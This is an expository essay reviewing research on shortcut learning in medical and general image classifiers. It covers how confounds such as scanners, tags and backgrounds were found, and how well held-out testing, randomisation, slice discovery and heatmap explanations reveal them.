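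Many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on chest X-rays early in the pandemic, when images of the disease were scarce. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Two accounts of their work, by the University of Washington's Allen School and in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, give the order of events:

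1. They suspected a problem because of how people had assembled the data, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another.
2. They trained networks by the published methods and tested them. The networks did well on held-out images from the original source, but on images from elsewhere their accuracy fell by half.
3. They used explanation methods to find the cues. Heatmaps highlighted text markers, arrows and the corners of images, as well as the lungs in some cases. They also used generative networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and looked at what had changed.
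4. They checked the result by editing images. Swapping the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray showed that the networks depended on it.

People on both sides of the dispute about explanation cite this study. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, cite it to support the view that testing on outside data is not enough and that clinical use requires more explainability. Supporters of testing can reply that the researchers knew the networks failed before they made the heatmaps. Knowing where the images came from was enough to raise suspicion, and an ordinary test on outside images was enough to confirm a problem.

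The explanation methods identified the cues the networks used, which the drop in accuracy could not do. Knowing the cues helps anyone who wants to repair a detector. It also matters because networks trained on the researchers' second collection lost accuracy elsewhere too, even though that collection came from a single region and seemed less likely to contain misleading differences. But the study does not show an explanation method finding a shortcut that nobody suspected.

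Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also provide a better argument against relying on outside tests. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from Stanford, then tested them on X-rays from NIH to measure how well the shortcut of looking for chest tubes worked at another hospital. With the largest training set, the AUC at NIH was 0.81 when all the patients with collapsed lungs had tubes and 0.66 when none did. The AUC was also 0.81 on a mixed group of patients at Stanford, so a tester who used only the first NIH group would have concluded that the network worked equally well at both hospitals.

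### Hip fractures and the scanner

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of a classifier's success came from such cues. The study used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, along with records about the patients and how staff had handled each scan. From the image alone, its models predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78, the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had marked the order "priority" with an AUC of 0.79.

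The scanner can be predicted from an image, but this does not prove that the fracture classifier relied on it. To test whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues compared the 207 fracture images in the test set with a similar number of images without fractures, matching the two groups on more and more variables. A classifier that detects the fracture itself should still separate the groups.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
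|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the classifier did no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex, the variables most often available in public datasets, would not have revealed this. The stress test required detailed records but no explanation of the network.

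The study's design made this result more likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and compressed the network's 2,048 output features into ten numbers. These steps may have removed the details of a fracture. The scanner model was the strongest predictor of eight of the ten numbers.

Gale and colleagues in Australia had trained a better classifier, which first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at high resolution. In the same kind of test, its AUC was 0.99 on both a random comparison group and a matched one. A shortcut that explained most of the performance at Mount Sinai had no visible effect there, although this evidence is weaker than it looks because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on. All the Australian patients came from emergency departments, where the links between fractures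 and hospital procedures were weaker.

As with the ink marks, a doctor may mistake the classifier's score for new evidence when it partly reflects something she already knows, such as a patient's recent fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the score with patient data as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86. The loss was small, but a radiologist could not correct for it without knowing what the classifier used.

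### What image encoders retain about the camera

Medical networks are often small and trained on narrow data. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar traces in 47 general-purpose image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to recognise or search for images. Pictures with similar content are supposed to get similar embeddings.

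The researchers processed photographs in different ways, such as saving them at one of six JPEG compression levels, and trained a simple classifier to guess the processing from an encoder's embedding of each photograph. Encoders trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about the processing. With the best of these, the classifier identified the compression level more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, even though people often can't see the differences.

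Camera traces were fainter. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each image to prevent the classifier from inferring the camera from the subject of the photograph. The classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-like encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether these traces affect recognition. Their classifier labelled a test image by finding the training images with the most similar embeddings. When all the training images had the same compression and the test image had a different one, accuracy hardly changed. But when training images from the wrong classes shared the test image's compression and those from the right class did not, accuracy fell sharply for some encoders. As in the pneumonia networks, the trace does harm when it is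 correlated with the label. They describe these arrangements as extreme cases that could still arise for particular images.

The type of camera had a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether each encoder could match the two pictures. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the wrong options came from a different type of camera than the picture being matched. For one of these encoders, the success rate fell below 85% when the wrong options came from the same type of camera as that picture.

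Encoders that learn from images without labels or captions were the least sensitive to camera traces. Their training usually includes heavy random changes to colour, blur and cropping, which would make these traces less useful. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-like model with and without such changes and found that they reduced the traces, but could not be certain of the cause in existing encoders.

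### From readable traces to shortcuts

Recent medical studies have found readable traces almost everywhere researchers have looked. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) argues that a network can use a feature as a shortcut only if the feature is present in its internal representation, but that this presence does not prove the network uses it. The evidence that networks use these traces as shortcuts varies a good deal.

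Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found that a network could tell four large X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. They also trained seven kinds of network to recognise diseases in each collection and tested them on the others. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on that collection but only 0.50 to 0.58 on Stanford's CheXpert. The same program had labelled both collections, so different labelling methods are unlikely to explain the drop. But the patients and the mix of diseases also differed, and some networks did well on collections they were not trained on. One network trained on CheXpert did better on a Spanish collection than on CheXpert itself.

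The evidence for a shortcut is weaker in a study of breast screening. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with a Canadian screening collection in which only about 1% of cases were suspicious. Adding abnormal cases from two outside collections lowered the AUC on Canadian images from 0.737 to 0.620. A classifier could identify an image's source with an AUC of 0.9998, even though all the images had been prepared in the same way. The researchers conclude that the outside cases pushed the network towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

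Another of their results casts doubt on this: they tested the networks on mixed sets in which every outside image was abnormal. A network that classified by source should have identified those images very easily, yet the AUC was only about 0.65. The outside cases may have hurt performance for a different reason, such as showing larger and more obvious lesions than screening usually finds.

In pathology, the errors themselves point to the hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large networks trained on microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways. For each image, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

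robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre

Only one network, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. The researchers then looked at images that a simple classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type because of misleading neighbours. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For the worst network, more than 95% of the closest ones did. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later analysis of 20 such networks by Kömen and colleagues, who found none fully robust. Networks trained on more data tended to do better. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

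In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) controlled the correlation directly. Photoacoustic scanners send light into the body and record the sound waves it produces. The team compared four scanners of the same make and model and found differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. After they corrected the visible faults in patient images from two of the scanners, a network could still tell the two scanners apart perfectly from the full image, and almost perfectly (AUC 0.98) from a patch of tissue 3 millimetres across imaged at several wavelengths.

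Visual inspection would not have revealed such a cue, and accuracy figures do not always reveal one either. *Mask of Truth* describes a glaucoma classifier whose performance showed no sign of shortcut learning, although other analyses raised concerns.

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied how strongly the disease was correlated with the scanner in the training images. The stronger the correlation, the more the diagnosis depended on the scanner. At the maximum correlation, the networks classified every patient from one scanner as sick and every patient from the other as healthy. When the training data contained no correlation, the networks performed about equally well on both scanners, even though the fingerprints were still in the images.

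## What tests can reveal, and what they miss

The argument's third premise is that nobody can count on a test to reveal a shortcut its designers have not thought of. How far this is true depends on the test. Some tests work only for a cue the tester already suspects, while others can expose a failure before anyone has a theory about it.

Researchers can test a classifier on images from a new place without a theory of which shortcut it might be using. Gwern mentions a competition to identify fish in photographs taken aboard boats. One entrant adapted a standard network and solved the problem almost immediately, but the network then failed on the organisers' validation images. The boat alone had been enough to predict the species. As with the wildlife cameras, the cause was not clear from the failure alone. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a classifier isn't using a shortcut, because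 the shortcut may work in the new place too, as chest tubes did for detecting collapsed lungs.

A tester can break the results down by subgroup using images she already has, but, as in the tank example, she has to suspect the cue and have enough exceptions to it. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on tissue images from two hospitals, where the hospital matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. Only four of the 200 validation images broke this pattern, two healthy and two cancerous. The classifier got one pair right and the other wrong, so its average accuracy over the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis was 75.0%. On a test set with 1,700 images of each combination, the average was 55.3%. Overall validation accuracy was 99.0%, so the breakdown gave a useful warning, but four images were far too few to measure the problem.

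### Controls that hide part of the image

An input control removes or replaces one part of every image. It can isolate a cause, as the radar experiments did for clutter, but someone has to choose which part to change.

Testers can hide the object in each image, leaving only the background, or hide everything except the object. As in the radar studies, they can train a new network on the masked images to measure how much those images reveal about the label. Testing a network already trained on whole images gives better evidence of what that network uses, though the blank areas may disrupt its predictions. If it follows the intended rule, it should do little better than chance on background-only images and keep most of its accuracy on object-only images.

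*Mask of Truth* ran both controls on chest X-rays and found the opposite. For all five conditions studied, networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A network trained with a box over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60, so the network was getting more than those three facts from the rest of the image.

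This does not prove that the networks used a shortcut, because hiding the lungs can leave the heart in view, and fluid around the lungs may show outside the mask. The experimenters therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the masked images. The resident found only 2 of the 35 instances of disease, which makes it less likely that the networks were using legitimate signs.

The mask itself can also reveal the correct label. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs shows their shape, which is why the experimenters repeated the test with a rectangular box. The size of a box can be a clue too, but Shaya's radar study avoided this by using a square of the same size for every vehicle in a dataset. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, which prevents a bright vehicle from affecting how the ground around it looks. The most direct check is to train a network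 on the mask alone, as Shaya did to test whether the square's position was a clue.

Even a well-designed mask cannot expose a misleading cue inside the object. *Mask of Truth* also covers glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the smaller cup inside it. Networks given only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, while those given everything else reached 0.58, which looked reassuring. The experimenters then enlarged the visible area in one class of images and left the other class unchanged. Even with the smallest enlargement, the networks trained on the disc alone separated the classes perfectly. They were evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, although disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

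### Searching for groups that fail

Slice discovery methods try to find a classifier's weak points without a prior guess. A slice is a group of images with something in common, and the aim is to find slices on which the classifier does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. A network such as CLIP turns each labelled image into an embedding.
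2. A clustering procedure groups the images by embedding, true label and the classifier's prediction, so that similar images with similar mistakes tend to end up together.
3. The method describes each group with the phrase whose embedding is closest to it.

Domino is a method for finding groups of inputs on which a classifier fails. The paper introducing it tested the method on 1,235 cases built from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known failing group. The classifier failed on some groups because of a misleading correlation, and on others because they were rare in training or had wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

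Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined a public benchmark of 886 such cases by Eyuboglu and colleagues and found that the classifier did better on a number of the supposedly failing groups than it did overall.

Newer results are still mixed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on four datasets with known failing groups. Each method returns a set of groups, and the researchers match each known group to the closest one. The table shows the share of the ten most typical images in the matched group that belong to the known group. All figures are for ordinary networks.

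| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | Simple clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 53% | 34% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Celebrity faces | 61% | 55% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 75% | 64% | 40% | 7% | 12% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 44% | 33% | 55% | 0% | 5% |

The bird result is striking because the link between birds and backgrounds is one of the most studied shortcuts in the field. About half of Domino's ten most typical images belonged to the right group, but only 5% of all images in the matched groups did. Someone then has to work out what the images share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret such groups, warned its participants that a group might be noisy or not fit any single description.

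Konforti and colleagues' own method did better, but it works only on networks that first predict a list of named features, such as "lake background", and then use them to predict the label. On one version of these networks, it scored between 83% and 100% on the four datasets, while Domino scored between 41% and 86%. For the bird images, someone had already thought to include the background in the list of features.

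The method also found a failure that nobody had planted. The network misclassified some landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly labeling them medium-sized. About 94% of the birds recorded as medium-sized in the data were waterbirds, so size had also become a cue. This is a counterexample to the strict reading of the premise, although size, like the background, was on the list of features.

Most evaluations use failures the researchers chose in advance. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used synthetic images to train models with known blind spots and found that success in finding them depended on how many a model had and which features defined them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) plants a correlation between medical devices and the absence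 of a collapsed lung. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, note that existing benchmarks mostly contain simplified correlations, so success rates could well be lower on the subtler cues in real image collections.

Slice discovery, too, can reveal a shortcut only if the images searched include exceptions to it. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that these images come from the same distribution as the training images. If the sky matches the label in every image searched, the sky rule makes no mistakes, and there is no failing group to discover.

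### Editing images with a generator

A tester can create the missing exceptions with an image generator. She might replace the clear sky behind a tank with cloud, change nothing else, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a related method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The method generates images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, then has a second model describe them. For the bird classifier, the descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

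*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tried to automate the whole search for shortcuts. Its method compares images that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with images it classifies correctly and confidently. Language and vision models turn the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The method then edits images to match each hypothesis and measures how much the classifier's score changes.

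The search identified the known shortcut in four of five datasets under a scoring rule fixed in advance. Under a stricter version of the rule, which mostly penalised plurals, it succeeded in two of five. In one run on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, it found the watermark only after the classifier was retrained to ignore the background.

Finding the right hypothesis was easier than making the right edit. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. A tester who trusted the check could conclude that the background was harmless even though most of the pictures still showed the original type of background. In another method from the same study, the editing network painted over the object, and CLIP, acting as the checker, still accepted 79–92% of those edits.

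Large edits can also change a score for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Alavi tested this with placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. The method wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos when its baseline was small pixel changes, and none when its baseline was placebo edits. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) also raises the concern that generated images may differ from real ones in ways that bias the test.

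### Too many combinations to test

Defenders of the premise can accept all these methods and still argue that testing is hopeless, because there are too many combinations of cues to test. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions might affect a classifier, such as whether there is snow, whether the vehicle is wet and whether the sun is low. Those conditions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Testing each combination with 100 images would take more than 100 million labelled images, and each additional condition would double that number.

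Alavi's experiments show that combinations of shortcuts matter. One network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on held-out images, but 0% on the worst of the 16 combinations of cues. Correcting one shortcut can also increase the errors caused by another. In the bird photographs with two shortcuts, training a classifier to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, because a helpful background had been making up for the watermark.

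A test designed to find cues can miss them when they support one another. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight added cues, then varied one cue at a time and checked whether the answers changed. In three of five runs, this test detected none of the cues, because the others outweighed the one that had changed.

A simple scoring rule shows how this happens. Suppose the object adds 1 point to the score for the right answer, and each of the eight cues adds 1 point if it agrees with the label and subtracts 1 if it does not. The classifier is right whenever the total is positive. If all eight cues agree, the total is 9. Reversing one cue lowers the total to 7, so the classifier is still right. It is wrong only when at least five cues are reversed. In Alavi's experiment, measuring changes in the score rather than checking for wrong answers revealed all eight cues, but this method requires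 access to the score.

The images in any test set also share circumstances that nobody has noticed. They may all come from the same model of camera, or from before a vehicle was repainted. More images of the same kind would not help. As Alavi explains, two causal accounts can fit the same data perfectly and still differ on which feature will remain reliable when conditions change.

A tester does not always have to try every combination. In the experiment with four cues, Alavi predicted the accuracy for every combination from the effects of changing single cues, and the predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. Those cues were artificial and separate from one another, so the result may not carry over to real conditions, which can interact. For example, snow may matter only when the sun is low.

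Varying all the conditions at once also uses images more efficiently. If the tester sets each of the 20 conditions by a separate coin toss for each of 1,000 images, every condition divides the same images into two groups of about 500. Each of the four combinations of any two conditions appears in about 250 images. A failure that requires ten particular conditions together would appear in only about one image, so the tester would probably miss it.

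### Randomising what nobody has named

The coin tosses would also reveal the eight cues that one-at-a-time testing missed. Five or more cues would point to the wrong answer in 93 of the 256 equally likely combinations, so the classifier in the example would get 36% of the images wrong. The tester would see these errors without deliberately changing any cue.

A researcher doesn't have to know what the shortcut cues are, as long as the way she collects images breaks their link to the label. Gwern quotes the lesson Thomas Dietterich drew from the insect photographs: "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If his students had photographed the specimens in random order, the bubbles in each day's images would have appeared with many classes.

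In general, a lottery decides which object goes in front of which camera, at what time and in what place. If c is any circumstance that depends on the time and place, and y is the label, then random assignment makes

P(c | y) = P(c)

Randomising the circumstances in which images are taken makes each circumstance equally likely for every label, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A classifier trained on such images has no reason to learn a circumstance as a shortcut. If a classifier has already learned a shortcut from other images, testing it on randomised images reveals the shortcut.

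The equation describes what to expect before the lottery, but chance can still leave an imbalance in a small collection. Suppose each class gets m independent sessions, and half of all sessions are cloudy. The difference between two classes' shares of cloudy sessions then has a standard deviation of √(1/(2m)), which is 7 percentage points for 100 sessions per class and 22 points for ten. If the weather lasts all day, taking more photographs in each session does not help, so a thousand photographs from ten days with tanks and ten days without still count as only ten sessions per class.

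A dispute over brain recordings shows how much the order of data collection can matter. Spampinato and colleagues trained a classifier to use the brain's electrical activity (EEG) to identify what kind of picture a person was looking at, and reported high accuracy. They had shown all the pictures of each class together in one block. *Training on the test set?* (2018) reports that accuracy fell to chance when the test data came from blocks absent from the training data. A classifier could also score almost perfectly when the labels matched the blocks but had nothing to do with the pictures.

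*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) explains that EEG signals drift over time, so a classifier can sort recordings by when they were made instead of by what the person saw. When experimenters showed the pictures in random order, accuracy dropped to chance. On a new set of recordings, also made with the pictures in random order, a classifier did modestly better than chance, so the signal contained some information about the pictures.

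The original researchers dispute this in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), where they blame the drift on their critics' unusually long sessions. They also tested recordings made while people looked at a blank screen between blocks, and found accuracy at or near chance, which suggests that drift contributed little to their own result. But they needed further experiments to defend that result, whereas random order would have ruled out drift as an explanation from the start, even if nobody had known that EEG signals drift.

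Randomisation therefore answers much of the case for the third premise, but not all of it, because it only covers circumstances that vary within the collection. If every image comes from one camera in one summer, neither the camera nor the season can predict the label. But we cannot learn from those images how the classifier will behave with another camera or in winter.

Some features also move with the object. If an army has only one example of an enemy tank, and that tank has a dent, the dent will be there at every location chosen by the lottery. The army would need more tanks of the same type to separate the type from the dent.

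Other links are outside the tester's control. She cannot assign pneumonia to patients, waterbirds to forests or an enemy's vehicles to parking places, but she can sometimes randomise part of the process. For example, a hospital may be able to choose at random which of two suitable scanners takes each hip X-ray. That would remove the link between fractures and scanners, though not the link between fractures and recent falls.

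## Whether heatmaps and similar explanations find unknown shortcuts

Randomizing when and where tanks are photographed cannot separate a type of tank from a dent that every photographed example of it shares. An explanation might, because if a classifier relied on the dent, a faithful heatmap would mark it. This is why the argument's fourth premise, that explanation can reveal a shortcut no tester has thought of, is appealing. How often explanation does so depends on how well it describes the network and whether the person reading it notices anything wrong.

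### How heatmaps assign importance

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient. If F(x) is the network's score for a label and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the heatmap shows |∂F/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter or darker. Several variants alter this calculation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients starts from a blank, usually black, image and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

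Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) measures how much each pixel contributed to the score that the image actually received. It starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. If zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i added to the input of unit j in the next layer, then unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the network's score.

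Heatmap methods can disagree about even a trivial classifier. Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier's score is F = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gradient heatmap mainly marks the first pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits the score of 13 into 3 and 10, so its heatmap mainly marks the second. Both are correct, but someone who did not know which method produced a heatmap could easily misread it.

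LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internal workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which for images works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with random sets of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's score f(z) for each copy z.
3. Fit a simple model g, which gives a weight to each of a small number of patches and adds up the weights of those still visible. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original.
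4. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

Explanations made of image patches cannot express every rule a classifier might use. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The detector in the tank story would pose the same problem if, as Fredkin suspected, it only told bright pictures from dim ones.

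### Shortcuts that explanations have uncovered

A heatmap describes one decision, and a shortcut may affect only some of the images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts many heatmaps into groups. The title of their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

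SpRAy first shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and measures how similar each pair is. One way to do this, which Delzer and Bender describe, is to give heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ the similarity

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let S be the table of these similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If the heatmaps formed k groups with no similarity between groups, the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S would have k eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a large jump between successive eigenvalues instead. She then inspects each group and decides whether it reflects a sensible way to recognise the object. A later version, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), plots the heatmaps as points on a plane so that people can look for clusters by eye.

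Lapuschkin and colleagues tried these methods on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One of their classifiers was a Fisher-vector model, an older design based on statistics of small image patches. It did well on held-out pictures of horses, but its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. No one had noticed the tag before. Removing it greatly weakened the classifier's response to horses, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

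The deep network they trained for comparison relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output. But SpRAy revealed a different shortcut in this network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the borders. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

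The padding is especially good evidence for the fourth premise because nobody had suspected it, and the researchers had not noticed it when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. It also shows how easily a person can miss a shortcut that is present in the heatmaps.

A heatmap also exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) cite work by Kauffmann and colleagues that used explanation methods to find similar effects in models trained without labels. So the premise is true if it means only that explanation sometimes reveals an unsuspected shortcut. But these successes don't show how often explanation fails. Researchers can't report shortcuts that nobody has found, so they have to plant shortcuts themselves to measure how often explanation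 misses them.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

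They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how many it reassigned to the cue's class. They classed a network as a shortcut model if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and as a normal model if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue.

For heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and made three comparisons:

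- **Known cue:** the shortcut model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the shortcut model's heatmap for an image without the cue, compared with the normal model's. A high value is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the two models' heatmaps for an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look as if it used the cue too.

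The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmap method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag reasonably well when the image contained it, but none marked the blur well. An engineer could therefore have used them to confirm a suspected tag, but would have had little evidence to confirm a suspected background blur.

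The false alarms are more troubling. On the dog pictures, the heatmaps of normal models resembled the ideal tag-only heatmap about as closely (similarity 0.73 to 0.81) as those of shortcut models (0.71 to 0.88), so a brightly marked tag was poor evidence that a model relied on it.

The figures for unknown cues are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on the researchers' scale, so the two models' heatmaps differed even on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods still gave no indication of the cue, but a similarity score does not measure whether a person would have found the difference suspicious.

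They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activity for those examples from its activity for other images. This gives a direction for the concept, and TCAV then calculates how fast the score for a label rises along that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between shortcut models and normal models.

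One proposed remedy is to let a program find the concepts by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The remaining kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a decision. For a tagged image, the top-ranked images included more tagged ones when the model relied on the shortcut than when it did not. To discover the shortcut this way, an engineer would first have to choose a tagged image and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

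### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

In these experiments, guided backpropagation marked the known tag best, but its heatmaps also differed least between shortcut models and normal models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and others, 2018) suggests a reason. It proposes replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what it learned. A related check compares the network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

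*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that a map of the edges in a picture can look coherent and have nothing to do with the decision. A printed tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges will mark the tag whether or not the network uses it.

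Not all heatmaps have this problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. The results of the checks also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked that object and passed. But passing shows only that a heatmap changes with the network, not that it describes the network correctly.

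### Whether people notice the shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether explanations help people spot a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They made the classifier bad on purpose, although later papers, including Delzer and Bender's, list it alongside accidental shortcuts such as the horse tag.

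Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

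The explanations helped a good deal, although some students may have changed their answers because they were seeing the pictures a second time. The conditions were also favourable, because snow is easy to see and name, and two of the ten pictures were exceptions to the shortcut, which allowed 12 students to guess it without any explanation.

Another of their experiments suggests that people without training can use explanations when the cues are easy to read. They trained two classifiers to label online posts as about Christianity or atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on religious websites, because it relied on incidental words such as "Posting". The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the websites. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have wrongly picked the first. People recruited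 online usually picked the second after seeing which words in a few posts mattered most to each classifier. But although anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, few people could say whether a patch of an X-ray has anything to do with arthritis.

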